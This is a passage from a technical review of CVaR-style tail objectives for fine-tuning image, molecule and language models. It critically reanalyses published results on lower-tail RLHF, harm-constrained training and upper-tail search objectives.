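The lower-tail result is very stable, although the illustrated run makes expected-reward fine-tuning look worse than it usually was. The wide spread in that method's results is about what one would expect if one run in five had reached the safe area by chance, with a cost of 90, and the other four had stayed near 259. The upper-tail result is less reliable, because FDC's standard deviation of 250 suggests that one of its five runs missed the lines of extreme reward. After one round, FDC was no better than expected-reward fine-tuning on either map (221.1 and 55.0), so its whole advantage came from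 the second round.

The training settings also differed. FDC trained for 2,000 steps in total and expected-reward fine-tuning for 1,000, and on the first map FDC's learning rate was 2,000 times as high. The listed KL weights are a billion for FDC and 0.29 for expected-reward fine-tuning. A weight of a billion would keep the model almost exactly at the base distribution, so the listed value is probably not the λ used in training. The maps show that the two objectives can move a model in opposite directions, but much of the gap may be due to these settings.

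### Fewer bad images

Wang and colleagues tested lower-tail fine-tuning on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the reward and a tail fraction of 0.2. They gave each method 82 hours on one GPU. Expected-reward fine-tuning and their own method, TFFT, each ran for 1,600 steps, and FDC ran for two rounds of 800 steps. Low-scoring images often failed to match part of the prompt. For a prompt describing an old fisherman with piercing blue eyes, they showed him with eyes of another colour.

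| | Average reward | Average of the worst fifth | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.271 ± 0.073 | −1.147 ± 0.034 | 0.350 ± 0.010 |
| Expected-reward fine-tuning | 0.852 ± 0.065 | −0.370 ± 0.035 | 0.306 ± 0.009 |
| FDC | 0.633 ± 0.067 | −0.604 ± 0.033 | 0.321 ± 0.009 |
| TFFT | 0.850 ± 0.063 | −0.306 ± 0.032 | 0.289 ± 0.008 |

TFFT has the highest average score for the worst fifth of images, with almost no loss in the overall average. The other four fifths of its images score only about 0.02 lower than those from expected-reward fine-tuning. But most of the improvement in the worst fifth does not require a tail objective, since expected-reward fine-tuning raised that average by 0.78 points and TFFT added another 0.06.

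That last step is small relative to the stated errors. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference between the models has an error of 0.047, so the gain of 0.064 is only about 1.4 times its error. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would give a more precise estimate, because much of the variation probably comes from some prompts being harder than others. The fall in diversity, from 0.306 to 0.289, is also about 1.4 times its error, so it is as well supported as the gain. Wang and colleagues interpret this fall as the loss of images that were unusual but poor.

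TFFT also scored highest on CLIP-Score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and on the human-preference score HPSv2. Neither was used in training. TFFT's lead over expected-reward fine-tuning was 0.002 on each, which is within the error.

The threshold helps explain why the two models are so similar. TFFT penalised images that scored below about 0.70. If the base model's rewards are roughly Gaussian, about two thirds of its images scored below that threshold. For those images, the pseudo-reward is the ordinary reward multiplied by five, plus a constant. It has a different shape only for the best third, where it is flat. The finished model also seems to miss its target. Under the same Gaussian assumption, about 43% of its images would still score below 0.70, compared with the 20% specified by the formula.

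FDC did poorly mainly because of how much computation it needs. Each of its two rounds had half the training steps of the other methods, and the model had improved less when the time ran out. A longer run might have closed the gap.

### A few exceptional molecules

For the upper tail, both teams fine-tuned FlowMol, a flow model that generates 3D molecules, using the negative of a computed energy as the reward. De Santi and colleagues worked with small organic molecules and tried to raise the average reward of the best 0.2%. FDC raised that average to 41.8, compared with 39.7 for expected-reward fine-tuning, but its average over all molecules was lower (27.5 compared with 29.1).

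An upper-tail objective should produce this trade-off, but other differences between the runs could have produced it too. FDC ran for 20 training steps and expected-reward fine-tuning for 240, and a model trained for only 20 steps would probably have a lower average whatever its objective. FDC also had no penalty for leaving the base model (λ = 0), only the separate penalty that limits each round, while expected-reward fine-tuning used λ = 0.0045. The best 0.2% is also a very small group, only ten molecules in a sample of 5,000.

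Wang and colleagues used a version of FlowMol trained on larger, drug-like molecules and targeted the best tenth of molecules. They drew 2,000 molecules from each model in each of three runs. Before scoring, they removed every molecule that failed a chemical validity check, because invalid structures sometimes get anomalously good energies. In the table, the column for the other nine tenths is calculated from the two averages before it.

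| | Average reward | Best tenth | Other nine tenths | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.9 ± 1.2 | 161.5 ± 10.6 | 6.4 | 87.4% |
| Expected-reward fine-tuning | 29.8 ± 0.6 | 167.1 ± 7.2 | 14.5 | 78.3% |
| FDC, three rounds | 29.7 ± 0.9 | 172.5 ± 11.8 | 13.8 | 82.7% |
| TFFT | 27.1 ± 2.3 | 183.4 ± 15.8 | 9.7 | 85.7% |

The results again fit the theory. Expected-reward fine-tuning more than doubled the average reward of the ordinary molecules but hardly changed that of the best tenth. TFFT improved the ordinary molecules less and the best tenth more. It trained in about a third of the time FDC took.

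However, TFFT's lead in the best tenth depends heavily on one molecule. Its top molecule scored 5,059, compared with 2,012 for FDC and 1,069 for expected-reward fine-tuning. About 1,714 of the 2,000 molecules in a TFFT run were valid, so the best tenth contains about 171. A score of 5,059 therefore adds about 30 points to that group's average in one run, or about 10 points to the mean of the three runs. If each method's top molecule came from one of its three runs, leaving out those molecules would cut TFFT's lead over expected-reward fine-tuning from 16 points to about 9.

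That molecule could also account for nearly all of the variation between TFFT's runs. If three runs were identical except that one contained it, their standard deviation would be 17, close to the reported 15.8. Even with the molecule included, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five under an ordinary t-test, assuming the reported errors are standard deviations over three runs.

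A chemist may reasonably care about finding just one outstanding molecule, but three runs are too few to show how often TFFT does so. The molecules would also need to be practical to make. On a standard scale of synthetic difficulty from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard), molecules from all four models averaged between 7.5 and 7.7.

Wang and colleagues also report that the methods' ranking changes between roughly the 94th and 99th percentiles of reward, where even the base model sometimes beats TFFT. They attribute this to the validity check, which removes some high-scoring but invalid molecules. However, the exact upper-tail solution's weights depend only on the reward and never decrease as it rises, so each of its reward percentiles must be at least as high as the base model's, even after invalid molecules are removed. TFFT's dips below the base model must therefore come from imperfect training or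 from chance.

### Validity and smaller tails

TFFT's clearest advantage in the molecule table is validity, where it leads expected-reward fine-tuning by 7.4 percentage points. The stated errors are at most one point, but they may cover only part of the uncertainty. Drawing 2,000 molecules repeatedly from one fixed model would already give a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the three runs look like three samples from the same trained model. A separate test with five runs for each tail fraction found much more variation:

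| Tail fraction q | Valid molecules |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78.1% ± 13.9 |
| 0.1 | 81.2% ± 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 69.4% ± 21.5 |
| 0.01 | 61.5% ± 27.6 |

With q = 0.1 in both cases, TFFT averaged 81.2% here, compared with 85.7% in the main experiment. Its lead over expected-reward fine-tuning would shrink to about three points if the latter stayed at 78.3%, but the effect of repeated training on that figure is unknown.

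Wang and colleagues conclude that aiming at a smaller tail makes optimisation harder and produces more invalid molecules. Average validity does fall once q drops below 0.1, but with a standard deviation of 27.6 over five runs, the drop from 81.2% to 61.5% is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The variation between runs is clearer than the decline. At q = 0.01, some runs must have produced mostly invalid molecules, or nearly so, so a developer who trains only once takes a large risk.

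### Do equal compute and equal λ make a fair comparison?

Comparing the methods at equal compute shows which one gives the better model for 82 GPU hours, but not whether the tail objective caused the difference, because one model may have moved further from the base model than the other.

Setting λ to the same value does not solve this. In the earlier Gaussian example, the same λ gave a KL divergence of 1.44 for the lower-tail solution and 1.00 for the exponential tilt. The image models were also far from both solutions. On ImageReward's original scale, λ was 0.01, small enough for exponential tilting to put nearly all the probability on images close to the best that the base model can produce for each prompt. An average reward of 0.85 suggests that training stopped long before that point. How far each model moved therefore depended mainly on the number of steps, the learning rate and the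 size of the pseudo-reward.

The diversity scores allow a rough guess at what a matched comparison would find. From the base model to expected-reward fine-tuning, the worst-fifth average rose by about 0.18 for each 0.01 of diversity lost. From expected-reward fine-tuning to TFFT, it rose by only 0.04 for the same loss. If expected-reward fine-tuning had continued until its diversity also fell to 0.289, it might have matched or beaten TFFT on the worst fifth. But the errors are large and returns usually diminish as training continues, so a matched comparison is still needed.

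For molecules, matching the two methods could favour TFFT instead. TFFT kept validity close to the base model's, which suggests that it changed the model less than expected-reward fine-tuning did. Stopping expected-reward fine-tuning early enough to keep 85.7% of molecules valid would reduce its gain in average reward, and the average for its best tenth of molecules would probably be between 161.5 and 167.1. TFFT might then lead on both averages.

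With Adjoint Matching, reporting an image model's KL divergence from the pretrained model would take almost no extra computation. Training already computes the difference between the current and pretrained velocity fields at every step. By Girsanov's theorem, these differences give the divergence between the two models' noisy paths, which is an upper bound on the divergence between their final images. A good test would be to fine-tune the expected-reward model to several strengths, plot the average reward of its worst fifth of images against the divergence, and check whether the TFFT model lies above the curve.

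Bobrin and colleagues give an example in which the tail average alone is a misleading score. Their base model produces points on two rings, and the reward is highest on either ring. For a lower-tail objective at q = 0.2 with a KL penalty, the numerically computed optimum covers both rings. FDC got a higher tail average than their own method, but its distribution missed the right-hand ring entirely and was further from the optimum.

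### Newer tests

There is still little independent evidence. Bobrin and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones on image and molecule benchmarks and is up to 20 times as fast.

Liang and Yu provide separate support for the lower tail with their method for steering a frozen image model. Instead of the tail alone, they maximise a weighted mixture of the average reward and the lower-tail average. For a mixing weight m between 0 and 1, the exponent of the best distribution is

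[ (1 − m) · r − m · (t − r)+ / q ] / λ

up to a constant. Outputs above the threshold still gain from a higher reward, which they do not under a pure lower-tail objective. The method improved tail results over its average-reward counterparts on heavy-tailed synthetic data and on Stable Diffusion, where the rewards were how well an image compresses and how attractive it is. Average results remained competitive. This suggests that the lower-tail effect is not peculiar to one training algorithm, but a method that steers each image during generation cannot confirm the size of the gain from fine-tuning.

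### Reproducing rare events

CVaR can also be used with generative models for purposes other than raising the reward of their outputs. In *Generating Informative Samples for Risk-Averse Fine-Tuning of Downstream Tasks* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues steer a diffusion model to generate inputs on which a second model makes large errors, then train the second model on those inputs to reduce the average of its largest errors. When the task was compressing wireless channel measurements and the tail fraction was very small, this improved the worst cases more than existing training methods did.

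Gamage and colleagues want a model to produce extreme events as often, and as extreme, as real data contains them. Many standard generators cannot do this, because they transform Gaussian noise too smoothly to create very large values. Reweighting under a KL penalty would not help either, since it cannot add events that the base model never produces. Their method therefore moves samples to new positions and leaves the base model's weights unchanged:

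1. Draw as many samples from the base model as there are data points.
2. Train a small network to tell the samples from the data. Its slope at each sample gives a direction that makes the two sets more alike.
3. Measure every point's distance from the origin, and average the largest distances in each set. If the samples' average is too low, push the most extreme samples outwards. If it is too high, pull them inwards.
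4. Move all the samples a small step and return to step 2, until they almost stop moving.

Step 3 is the CVaR part, and its push is proportional to the gap between the two averages. The tail is only three points out of the whole set. Larger tails worked poorly in a test on two-dimensional data with very heavy tails. The overall error started at 7.13 and fell to 1.08 with the three-point tail, but only to 6.01 with a tail fraction of 0.05. Many distributions share the same average over a large tail, so the gap can close while the most extreme values are still wrong.

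The hardest real dataset was 20 years of daily flow at 64 river gauges in the Ohio River basin. Gamage and colleagues started from seven generative models, most of them built for heavy-tailed data. The tail error is the average logarithmic error in the probability of exceeding flows from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile. The last column converts it into a typical factor by which that probability is wrong.

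| Base model | Type | Overall error, before → after | Tail error, before → after | Typical factor, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lip-KL-GPA | moving samples | 0.21 → 0.12 | 1.74 → 0.15 | 5.7 → 1.2 |
| TTF | normalising flow | 0.59 → 0.12 | 0.23 → 0.15 | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| Tail-GAN | adversarial network | 0.69 → 0.24 | 0.92 → 0.20 | 2.5 → 1.2 |
| t-EDM | diffusion | 0.19 → 0.08 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 1.3 → 1.1 |
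| SHD | diffusion | 18.4 → 0.19 | 2.63 → 0.20 | 14 → 1.2 |
| DLPM | diffusion | 277 → 0.41 | 3.94 → 0.37 | 51 → 1.4 |
| mTAF | normalising flow | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.70 → 0.18 | 2.0 → 1.2 |

Both errors fell for every model. The geometric mean reduction was a factor of 9.5 for the overall error and 5.4 for the tail error. Much of this reduction comes from SHD and DLPM, the two models that started out worst. For the other five, the factors are about 2.5 and 4. With TTF, whose tail was already good, the tail error fell at only 45 of the 64 gauges.

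The same settings also worked on stock portfolios and two synthetic datasets. Counting both error measures, 55 of the 56 errors fell, and the other, a tail error, rose from 0.138 to 0.149.

The Lip-KL-GPA row comes closest to testing the CVaR term itself, because that model already moves samples in the same way but without step 3. Its tail error on the river data fell from 1.74 to 0.15. The extra steps may also have contributed, so a cleaner control would be to run the method for just as long without the CVaR term.

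These results are stronger than those for images and molecules in one respect, because the target is real data and the error has a clear meaning. However, the method adjusts the samples using all 7,305 days of the 20-year record, and the errors compare the samples with those same days. A low error therefore means that the samples reproduce the floods on record. Testing whether they also give the right probability for a larger flood would require data from years that the method had not used.

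## Does lower-tail training make language models safer than ordinary reward training?

Language models trained on their worst outputs have usually scored better on difficult prompts than models trained on the average reward. The published comparisons do not show that the tail objective caused this, because the tail-trained models often improved on average reward too. One version of the method puts the KL penalty inside the tail average, so its ideal model is the same exponential tilt for every tail fraction.

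### Risk-Averse RLHF

Risk-Averse RLHF, the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, adapts the CVaR policy gradient of Tamar and colleagues to language models. Policy gradient methods sample outputs from a model and make each one more or less probable depending on its score. For a fixed threshold t, differentiating the lower-tail formula gives

gradient = average of [ −(t − r(x))+ / q · ∇ log p(x) ]

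where ∇ log p(x) is the change in the model's weights that raises the probability of output x fastest. The factor in front of it is never positive. An output below the threshold becomes less probable in proportion to its shortfall, and an output above the threshold has no direct effect.

Each training iteration of Risk-Averse RLHF has five steps:

1. Draw 128 prompts and generate one continuation for each.
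2. Score every continuation with the reward model.
3. Keep only the continuations with the lowest scores.
4. Update the model on these with PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, using the regularised reward.
5. Adjust λ according to the KL divergence measured on the same continuations.

The share of the batch kept in step 3 is 100% for the first 30 iterations. It then falls steadily, reaching the chosen q (0.4 for film reviews and 0.2 for one of the toxicity tasks) when 95% of the run is over. The film-review run had 194 iterations, so only the last ten used 40% of the batch, and the average update used about 73%.

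Running PPO on the kept continuations differs from following the exact gradient above. The exact gradient compares each score with the threshold, whereas PPO compares it with a learned prediction of the score, trained only on the kept continuations. Suppose a prompt's answers score 0, 1 or 10 with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. With q = 0.2, the method keeps the answers scoring 0 and 1. A score of 1 then exceeds PPO's prediction, so PPO makes that answer more probable, although it is the second-worst outcome. The distortion is smaller when the prompt largely determines whether an answer falls in the tail, which may often be true of toxic prompts.

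### Blindness to success

Training only on failures can miss rare successes, which Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". In the worst 5% of episodes in their maze, the program either pays a guard on the short route or never reaches the target. Training on these episodes leaves out the ones that take the safe long route, so the program never learns to take it.

The problem is worst when many episodes tie for the lowest score. Under standard CVaR training in the maze, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, and all had the same low return. The threshold then equals that return, every shortfall is zero, and so is the gradient. The same thing happens to Flow Density Control with pass/fail rewards. If a share b of episodes ties for the lowest score and b is larger than q, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

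n · exp( −2N(b − q)² )

where N is the number of episodes per batch. Greenberg and colleagues give an example with N = 400, q = 0.05 and b = 0.25, in which even a million steps offer less than one chance in ten million. For a language model trained for 288 steps with batches of 128, q = 0.2 and 40% of answers tied at the bottom, the bound is about 1%.

The remedy has two parts. Training starts with the whole batch and gradually narrows to the worst fraction, so that the program is trained on successful strategies first. A separate sampler generates difficult conditions, such as mazes with a guard, more often. This offsets the waste of discarding most of each batch, because sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most q times its usual value. With both parts, the program learned faster and reached a higher average return and a higher lower-tail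 average in three test environments.

Chaudhary and colleagues adopted the gradual schedule and began with a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, which already produced some good continuations of bad prompts. The initial full-batch phase seems to have mattered little on film reviews. Shortening it from 30 iterations to one changed the average test score from 1.57 to 1.62, although they still narrowed the batch gradually afterward. Classifier scores rarely tie exactly, so training is less likely to stall completely there than in the maze.

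### Results on difficult prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues tested language models on three tasks. On IMDB, the model completes a film review and is rewarded for positive sentiment. On Jigsaw (comments from Wikipedia talk pages) and RealToxicityPrompts (sentences from the web), it is rewarded for a non-toxic continuation. Most tests used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and one used GPT-J, with six billion. The table shows the average score on the most negative or toxic test prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs where available.

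| Task | Base model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-Averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| IMDB, GPT-J (one run) | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The gain over ordinary RLHF is about ten times its standard error on Jigsaw and five times on RealToxicityPrompts. On IMDB it is only about twice its standard error, too small to distinguish reliably from chance with three runs. The GPT-J test is even weaker evidence because, to save memory, it measured the KL penalty against a fine-tuned GPT-2 instead of GPT-J, and a time limit stopped training after 70% of the data.

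Risk-Averse RLHF also raised the average reward over all prompts, from 4.29 to 4.58 on RealToxicityPrompts and from 1.01 to 1.24 with GPT-J. An exact lower-tail solution cannot have a higher average reward than the exponential tilt at the same KL divergence, so either the tail-trained models moved further from the base model or ordinary RLHF did not reach its optimum.

There are signs of the first. On IMDB, lowering q from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76, whereas a pure trade-off between the tail and the average would have lowered it. The perplexity of human-written positive reviews, which measures how improbable the model finds them, rose from 46.3 to 48.6. Both methods had the same target for the KL divergence, but their actual divergences could differ. In these runs, λ could change by at most 0.26% per iteration, so it could rise only from 0.2 to 0.33 over the whole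 IMDB run. Risk-Averse RLHF also measured the divergence only on the continuations it kept, so continuations of easy prompts gradually stopped counting towards the penalty.

A better score does not necessarily mean a safer model, especially on IMDB. One prompt described a film as awful and its plot as stupid, and ended with "The acting". The Risk-Averse RLHF model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary model's continuation. The toxicity tasks are closer to safety, but they too used the same classifier for the training reward and the evaluation.

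### One model for every tail fraction

A developer using Risk-Averse RLHF has to choose the tail fraction q before training. Liu and colleagues instead train a single model that takes q as an input, so a user can ask for more caution in a medical setting than in casual conversation. For each update, they draw eight prompts, assign each a q between 0.1 and 0.9, and generate 32 answers per prompt.

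A small second network predicts the threshold t from the prompt and q, which replaces sorting. Training raises the prediction when fewer than a fraction q of the answers fall below it and lowers it when more do. The policy gradient also gains a term, because the regularised reward depends on the model's own probabilities. This term averages to zero in ordinary RLHF but not in a tail, so every answer below the threshold gets an extra push of λ/q towards lower probability.

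Liu and colleagues make the model respond to q by adding five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers and using a gating network to mix them in proportions that depend on q. For the main model, Pythia-70M, this adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time. Stating q in the prompt worked less well. Blending the next-token scores of two separately trained models also worked less well, because a blend cannot make an answer common if both models rarely give it.

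The evaluation draws 64 answers to each prompt and averages the lowest plain rewards. The Safe-RLHF benchmark consists of prompts from 19 categories of harm, and its score is the negative of a harm prediction. The fixed-q models in the table come from Risk-Averse RLHF.

| Pythia-70M model | Safe-RLHF, worst fifth | Safe-RLHF, worst four fifths | IMDB, worst fifth | IMDB, worst four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
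| Base | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained at q = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at q = 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Trained at q = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Conditioned on q | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The conditioned model matches or slightly beats the best fixed model in every column, although it was never trained at q = 0.2 or q = 0.8. The baselines don't include a plain RLHF model. The closest is the model trained at q = 0.9, where training discards at most a tenth of each batch.

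On Safe-RLHF, training at q = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raises the worst-fifth score by 2.9 points, about 20 times its standard error. It also raises the worst-four-fifths score, which is close to the q = 0.9 model's own training objective. As with GPT-2, the smaller tail fraction seems to have trained the model more effectively overall. On IMDB, training at q = 0.1 lowers the worst-four-fifths score from 0.89 to 0.79. This is the expected direction for a trade-off, but the difference is smaller than its standard error, because each score has a standard deviation of about 0.25 over five runs.

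Some of the figures also contradict each other. Sentiment scores on IMDB cannot exceed 1, so if a model's worst fifth averages 0.29, its worst four fifths can average at most (0.2 · 0.29 + 0.6 · 1) / 0.8 = 0.82, but the published value is 0.89. On Safe-RLHF, the averages for the model trained at q = 0.7 imply that the middle fifth of its answers averages 12.6 and the next better fifth only 10.3. Either some of the numbers are wrong, or the columns do not describe the same models and prompts.

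The results for the larger models should not count as independent confirmation. For Pythia-2.8B, every score of the fixed-q models equals the Pythia-70M score plus a constant, which is 0.05 on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all 20 fixed-q scores on Safe-RLHF are 0.11 or 0.12 above those of Pythia-70M. Separately trained models would almost never differ so regularly, and Liu and colleagues do not explain the pattern. It is also odd that Llama, which had already had safety training, scores −2.70 on the worst fifth before fine-tuning, barely above Pythia-70M's −2.83.

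Liu and colleagues also used another language model, Gemma 4, to judge the answers. It rated the conditioned model above the base model on Safe-RLHF every time, and rated separately trained models above the conditioned one in 52% to 56% of comparisons. These results support the claim that training reduced harm, but the judge did not compare a tail-trained model with one given ordinary reward training.

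### When the KL penalty is inside the tail

Earlier sections subtracted the KL penalty from the tail average, but Liu and colleagues take the tail average of the regularised reward, R, which already includes the penalty. For any distribution p and any tail fraction q,

lower-tail CVaR of R ≤ average of R = λ · log Z − λ · KL(p ‖ p*) ≤ λ · log Z

where p* is the exponential tilt. The first step holds because the worst outputs cannot average more than all outputs together. The equality is the identity that proved exponential tilting optimal. Under p*, every output has the same regularised reward, λ · log Z, so its worst fraction also averages λ · log Z. The exponential tilt is therefore the unique optimum for every q, and the tail fraction has no effect on the ideal model.

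The earlier example, with one good and one bad answer that start equally likely, shows why. With λ = 0.5, if the model gives the good answer more often than the tilt's 88%, the good answer has the lower regularised reward. It therefore counts as the worst answer, and the tail objective pushes the model back towards the tilt.

The way an objective combines the tail and the penalty therefore makes a large difference. The table uses the same two answers, with λ = 0.5 and q = 0.2.

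| Objective | Share of bad answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Average reward minus KL penalty | 12% |
| Tail average of the regularised reward | 12% |
| Average regularised reward of the outputs with the lowest plain reward | 5.5% |
| Tail average of the plain reward, minus KL penalty | 0.005% |

The result also holds when the tail covers the answers to all prompts together. Under the tilt, the regularised reward is constant for each prompt x, at λ · log Z(x), but differs between prompts. For any threshold t and any other model, the average shortfall on a prompt satisfies

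average of (t − R)+ ≥ (t − average of R)+ ≥ (t − λ · log Z(x))+

The first inequality holds because the positive part is a convex function, and the second because the average of R is at most λ · log Z(x). The tilt attains the right-hand side for every prompt, so it has the smallest possible shortfall at every threshold and thus the highest tail average. It is no longer the only optimum, because a model can differ from the tilt on easy prompts without lowering the tail average, as long as all its regularised rewards on those prompts stay above the threshold.

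The proof assumes that the model can produce any distribution of answers to each prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so improving the answers to one prompt can make the answers to another worse. Training on the lower tail across prompts then favours the hard ones. The choice of q can also matter if training stops before reaching the optimum. The gradient from each bad answer is multiplied by 1/q, so a smaller q may remove bad answers sooner even if the optimum is the same.

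These are the only two ways q can affect the conditioned model of Liu and colleagues, because their algorithm compares the regularised reward with the threshold. In one test, they varied the q given to the model but always measured the worst fifth of answers. On Safe-RLHF, the score fell from 8.55 at q = 0.16 to 6.12 at q = 0.46. A fully trained model without parameter limits would have scored the same at both settings, so better training could weaken the control the method is meant to provide.

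Risk-Averse RLHF has a third source of differences, which is the reward it uses to rank continuations. Chaudhary and colleagues describe an algorithm that ranks them by the fixed reward model's score and uses the regularised reward only for the update, as in the third row of the table. But they also write that they chose the regularised reward to measure risk in both quality and language, which fits the second row better. If the algorithm does rank by the fixed reward model's score, q can change the ideal model.

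### Worst answers or worst prompts

Risk-Averse RLHF takes its tail across prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues take a separate tail for each prompt. Taking the tail across prompts fits the aim that Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues give for their method. In the slides for their talk, *Risk Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, they object that the average reward neglects "worst case prompts".

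The two tails can favour different improvements. Suppose that 80% of prompts are harmless and get answers that score 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The other 20% are hostile, and their answers always score 2. With q = 0.2, the tail averages are:

| | Worst fifth of all answers | Worst fifth for each prompt, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Answers to hostile prompts improve to 4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
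| Answers to harmless prompts never score 0 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

Lower-tail training can target the worst responses across all prompts or the worst responses to each prompt. Training across all prompts gains more from better handling of hostile prompts than from reliability on ordinary ones, so it suits a developer worried about misuse. If the developer instead wants no user to get an unlucky answer to a reasonable question, a tail for each prompt is a better fit, because it gains far more from reliability on ordinary prompts. The tail across all prompts also depends on the mix of prompts in training, so adding more hostile prompts can push failures on harmless ones out of the tail entirely.

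Chaudhary and colleagues select test prompts by the sentiment or toxicity of the prompt itself, then average over the continuations. Their results show better typical behaviour on hard prompts, but the average could hide a rare, severe failure. Liu and colleagues examine the worst of only 64 answers per prompt. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers has a 6% chance of appearing among those 64.

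### Limits on a separate harm score

A single reward mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It then maximises the reward minus a penalty for cost, while keeping the average cost below a limit. The earlier objection to averages applies here, because a low average can hide rare but very harmful answers. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero.

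Several later methods still limit the average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets this limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates text.

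Limiting the tail of the cost avoids the problem with the KL penalty, because the cost contains no penalty term. Let c(x) be the cost of an answer and μ the weight that enforces a limit on the average cost of the most harmful fraction q. By the rule used earlier for all three objectives, the best distribution is

p*(x) = p0(x) · exp( [ r(x) − μ · (c(x) − t)+ / q ] / λ ) / Z

Training reweights answers with a cost below t by helpfulness alone, as in exponential tilting. Above t, each additional unit of harm sharply lowers an answer's probability. With a limit on the average cost, the expression in brackets is r(x) − μ · c(x), so a small reduction in harm counts as much for an already harmless answer as for a dangerous one.

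*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that constrains the whole cost distribution. RAD pools each model's answers across prompts, ranks them by cost, and compares the current model with a reference model at each quantile. A developer can weight the quantiles equally or give more weight to the most harmful ones, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR. Training requires the weighted sum of the cost reductions to reach a set amount.

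RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF on BeaverTails, the dataset used for training, and on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. Its helpfulness remained competitive. This is the most direct evidence that looking beyond average harm can help. However, Safe RLHF caps average harm at a fixed value, while RAD requires an improvement over the reference model, so the difference in results may come from one limit being stricter.

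RAD's training constraint also does not guarantee a safer tail, because it adds up the decreases in cost across quantiles and leaves out the increases. If the cost fell by 1 for 99% of answers and rose by 100 for the most harmful 1%, the equally weighted constraint would show an improvement of 0.99, although the average cost would have risen. Putting all the weight on the worst 1% would catch this case, but a decrease in one part of that tail could still hide an increase in another. A constraint that adds up the increases in cost and requires the total to be zero would rule out both cases.

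## Which objective helps when only the best of many attempts counts?

A search for a formula, a faster program or a proof needs only one success, so the average reward can be a poor objective. Several others put more weight on the best attempts, and they differ mainly in how strongly they do so.

### Training on the top fraction

In deep symbolic regression, Petersen and colleagues trained their formula-writing network on the upper-tail CVaR of its rewards. For a fixed threshold t, the gradient mirrors the lower-tail one for language models:

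gradient = average of [ (r(x) − t)+ / q · ∇ log p(x) ]

Petersen and colleagues called this the risk-seeking policy gradient. Their network starts untrained, so it has no base model to stay close to, and they use a bonus for varied outputs instead of a KL penalty.

The tests covered 12 standard formulas, with 100 searches for each and two million candidates per search. Training on the top fraction recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of searches, compared with 46.7% for the same network trained with the ordinary policy gradient. The gap was widest for long polynomials. For the sum of the first six powers of x, the success rates were 100% and 1%. A third version, which learned to imitate the best formulas found so far, succeeded in 75.2% of searches, so a different way of focusing on the top samples achieved about three quarters of the gain. When the target was √x, ordinary training ended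 with a higher average reward but found the formula in 5% of searches, compared with 96% for training on the top fraction.

*A machine learning framework for uncovering stochastic nonlinear dynamics from noisy data* (2026) uses the same method with q = 0.05, except that it compares each formula in the top 5% with the group's average instead of the threshold. A formula in the top 5% but below the group's average then becomes less probable, which never happens with the exact gradient.

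### Exponential tilting is not exponential utility

"Exponential weights" can refer to two different things. Exponential tilting is the solution to an average-reward problem. Exponential utility is an objective that itself favours the upper tail:

U(p) = (1/θ) · log( average of exp(θr) under p )

For positive θ, U lies between the average reward, which it approaches as θ shrinks to zero, and the highest possible reward, which it approaches as θ grows. Negative values of θ give more weight to the lower tail. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori et al., 2026) shows that for small θ, U is roughly the average plus θ/2 times the variance, so at small positive θ, spread in either direction raises U. The two earlier models both have an average of 5.5 and a variance of 2.25, but one occasionally scores 1 and the other occasionally scores 10. Their utilities are almost equal at θ = 0.1, at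 5.60 and 5.63, but at θ = 1 they are 5.90 and 7.76.

As shown earlier, tilting reaches a value of λ · log Z, so U(p) is the best penalised average reward that tilting p once more can achieve with a KL weight of 1/θ. Maximising U therefore produces a model that is good after a further round of selection.

To find the first variation, move a small probability ε from output y to output x. The average of exp(θr), which we can call M, changes by ε · ( exp(θr(x)) − exp(θr(y)) ). Taking the logarithm divides this change by M, so

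g(x) = exp(θ r(x)) / (θM)

With a KL penalty, the first-variation rule then gives

p*(x) = p0(x) · exp( exp(θ r(x)) / (λθM*) ) / Z

where M* is the average of exp(θr) under p* itself. The reward now enters through an exponential inside the exponent. For positive θ, U is concave in the distribution, as upper-tail CVaR is, so a solution of this equation is the unique optimum.

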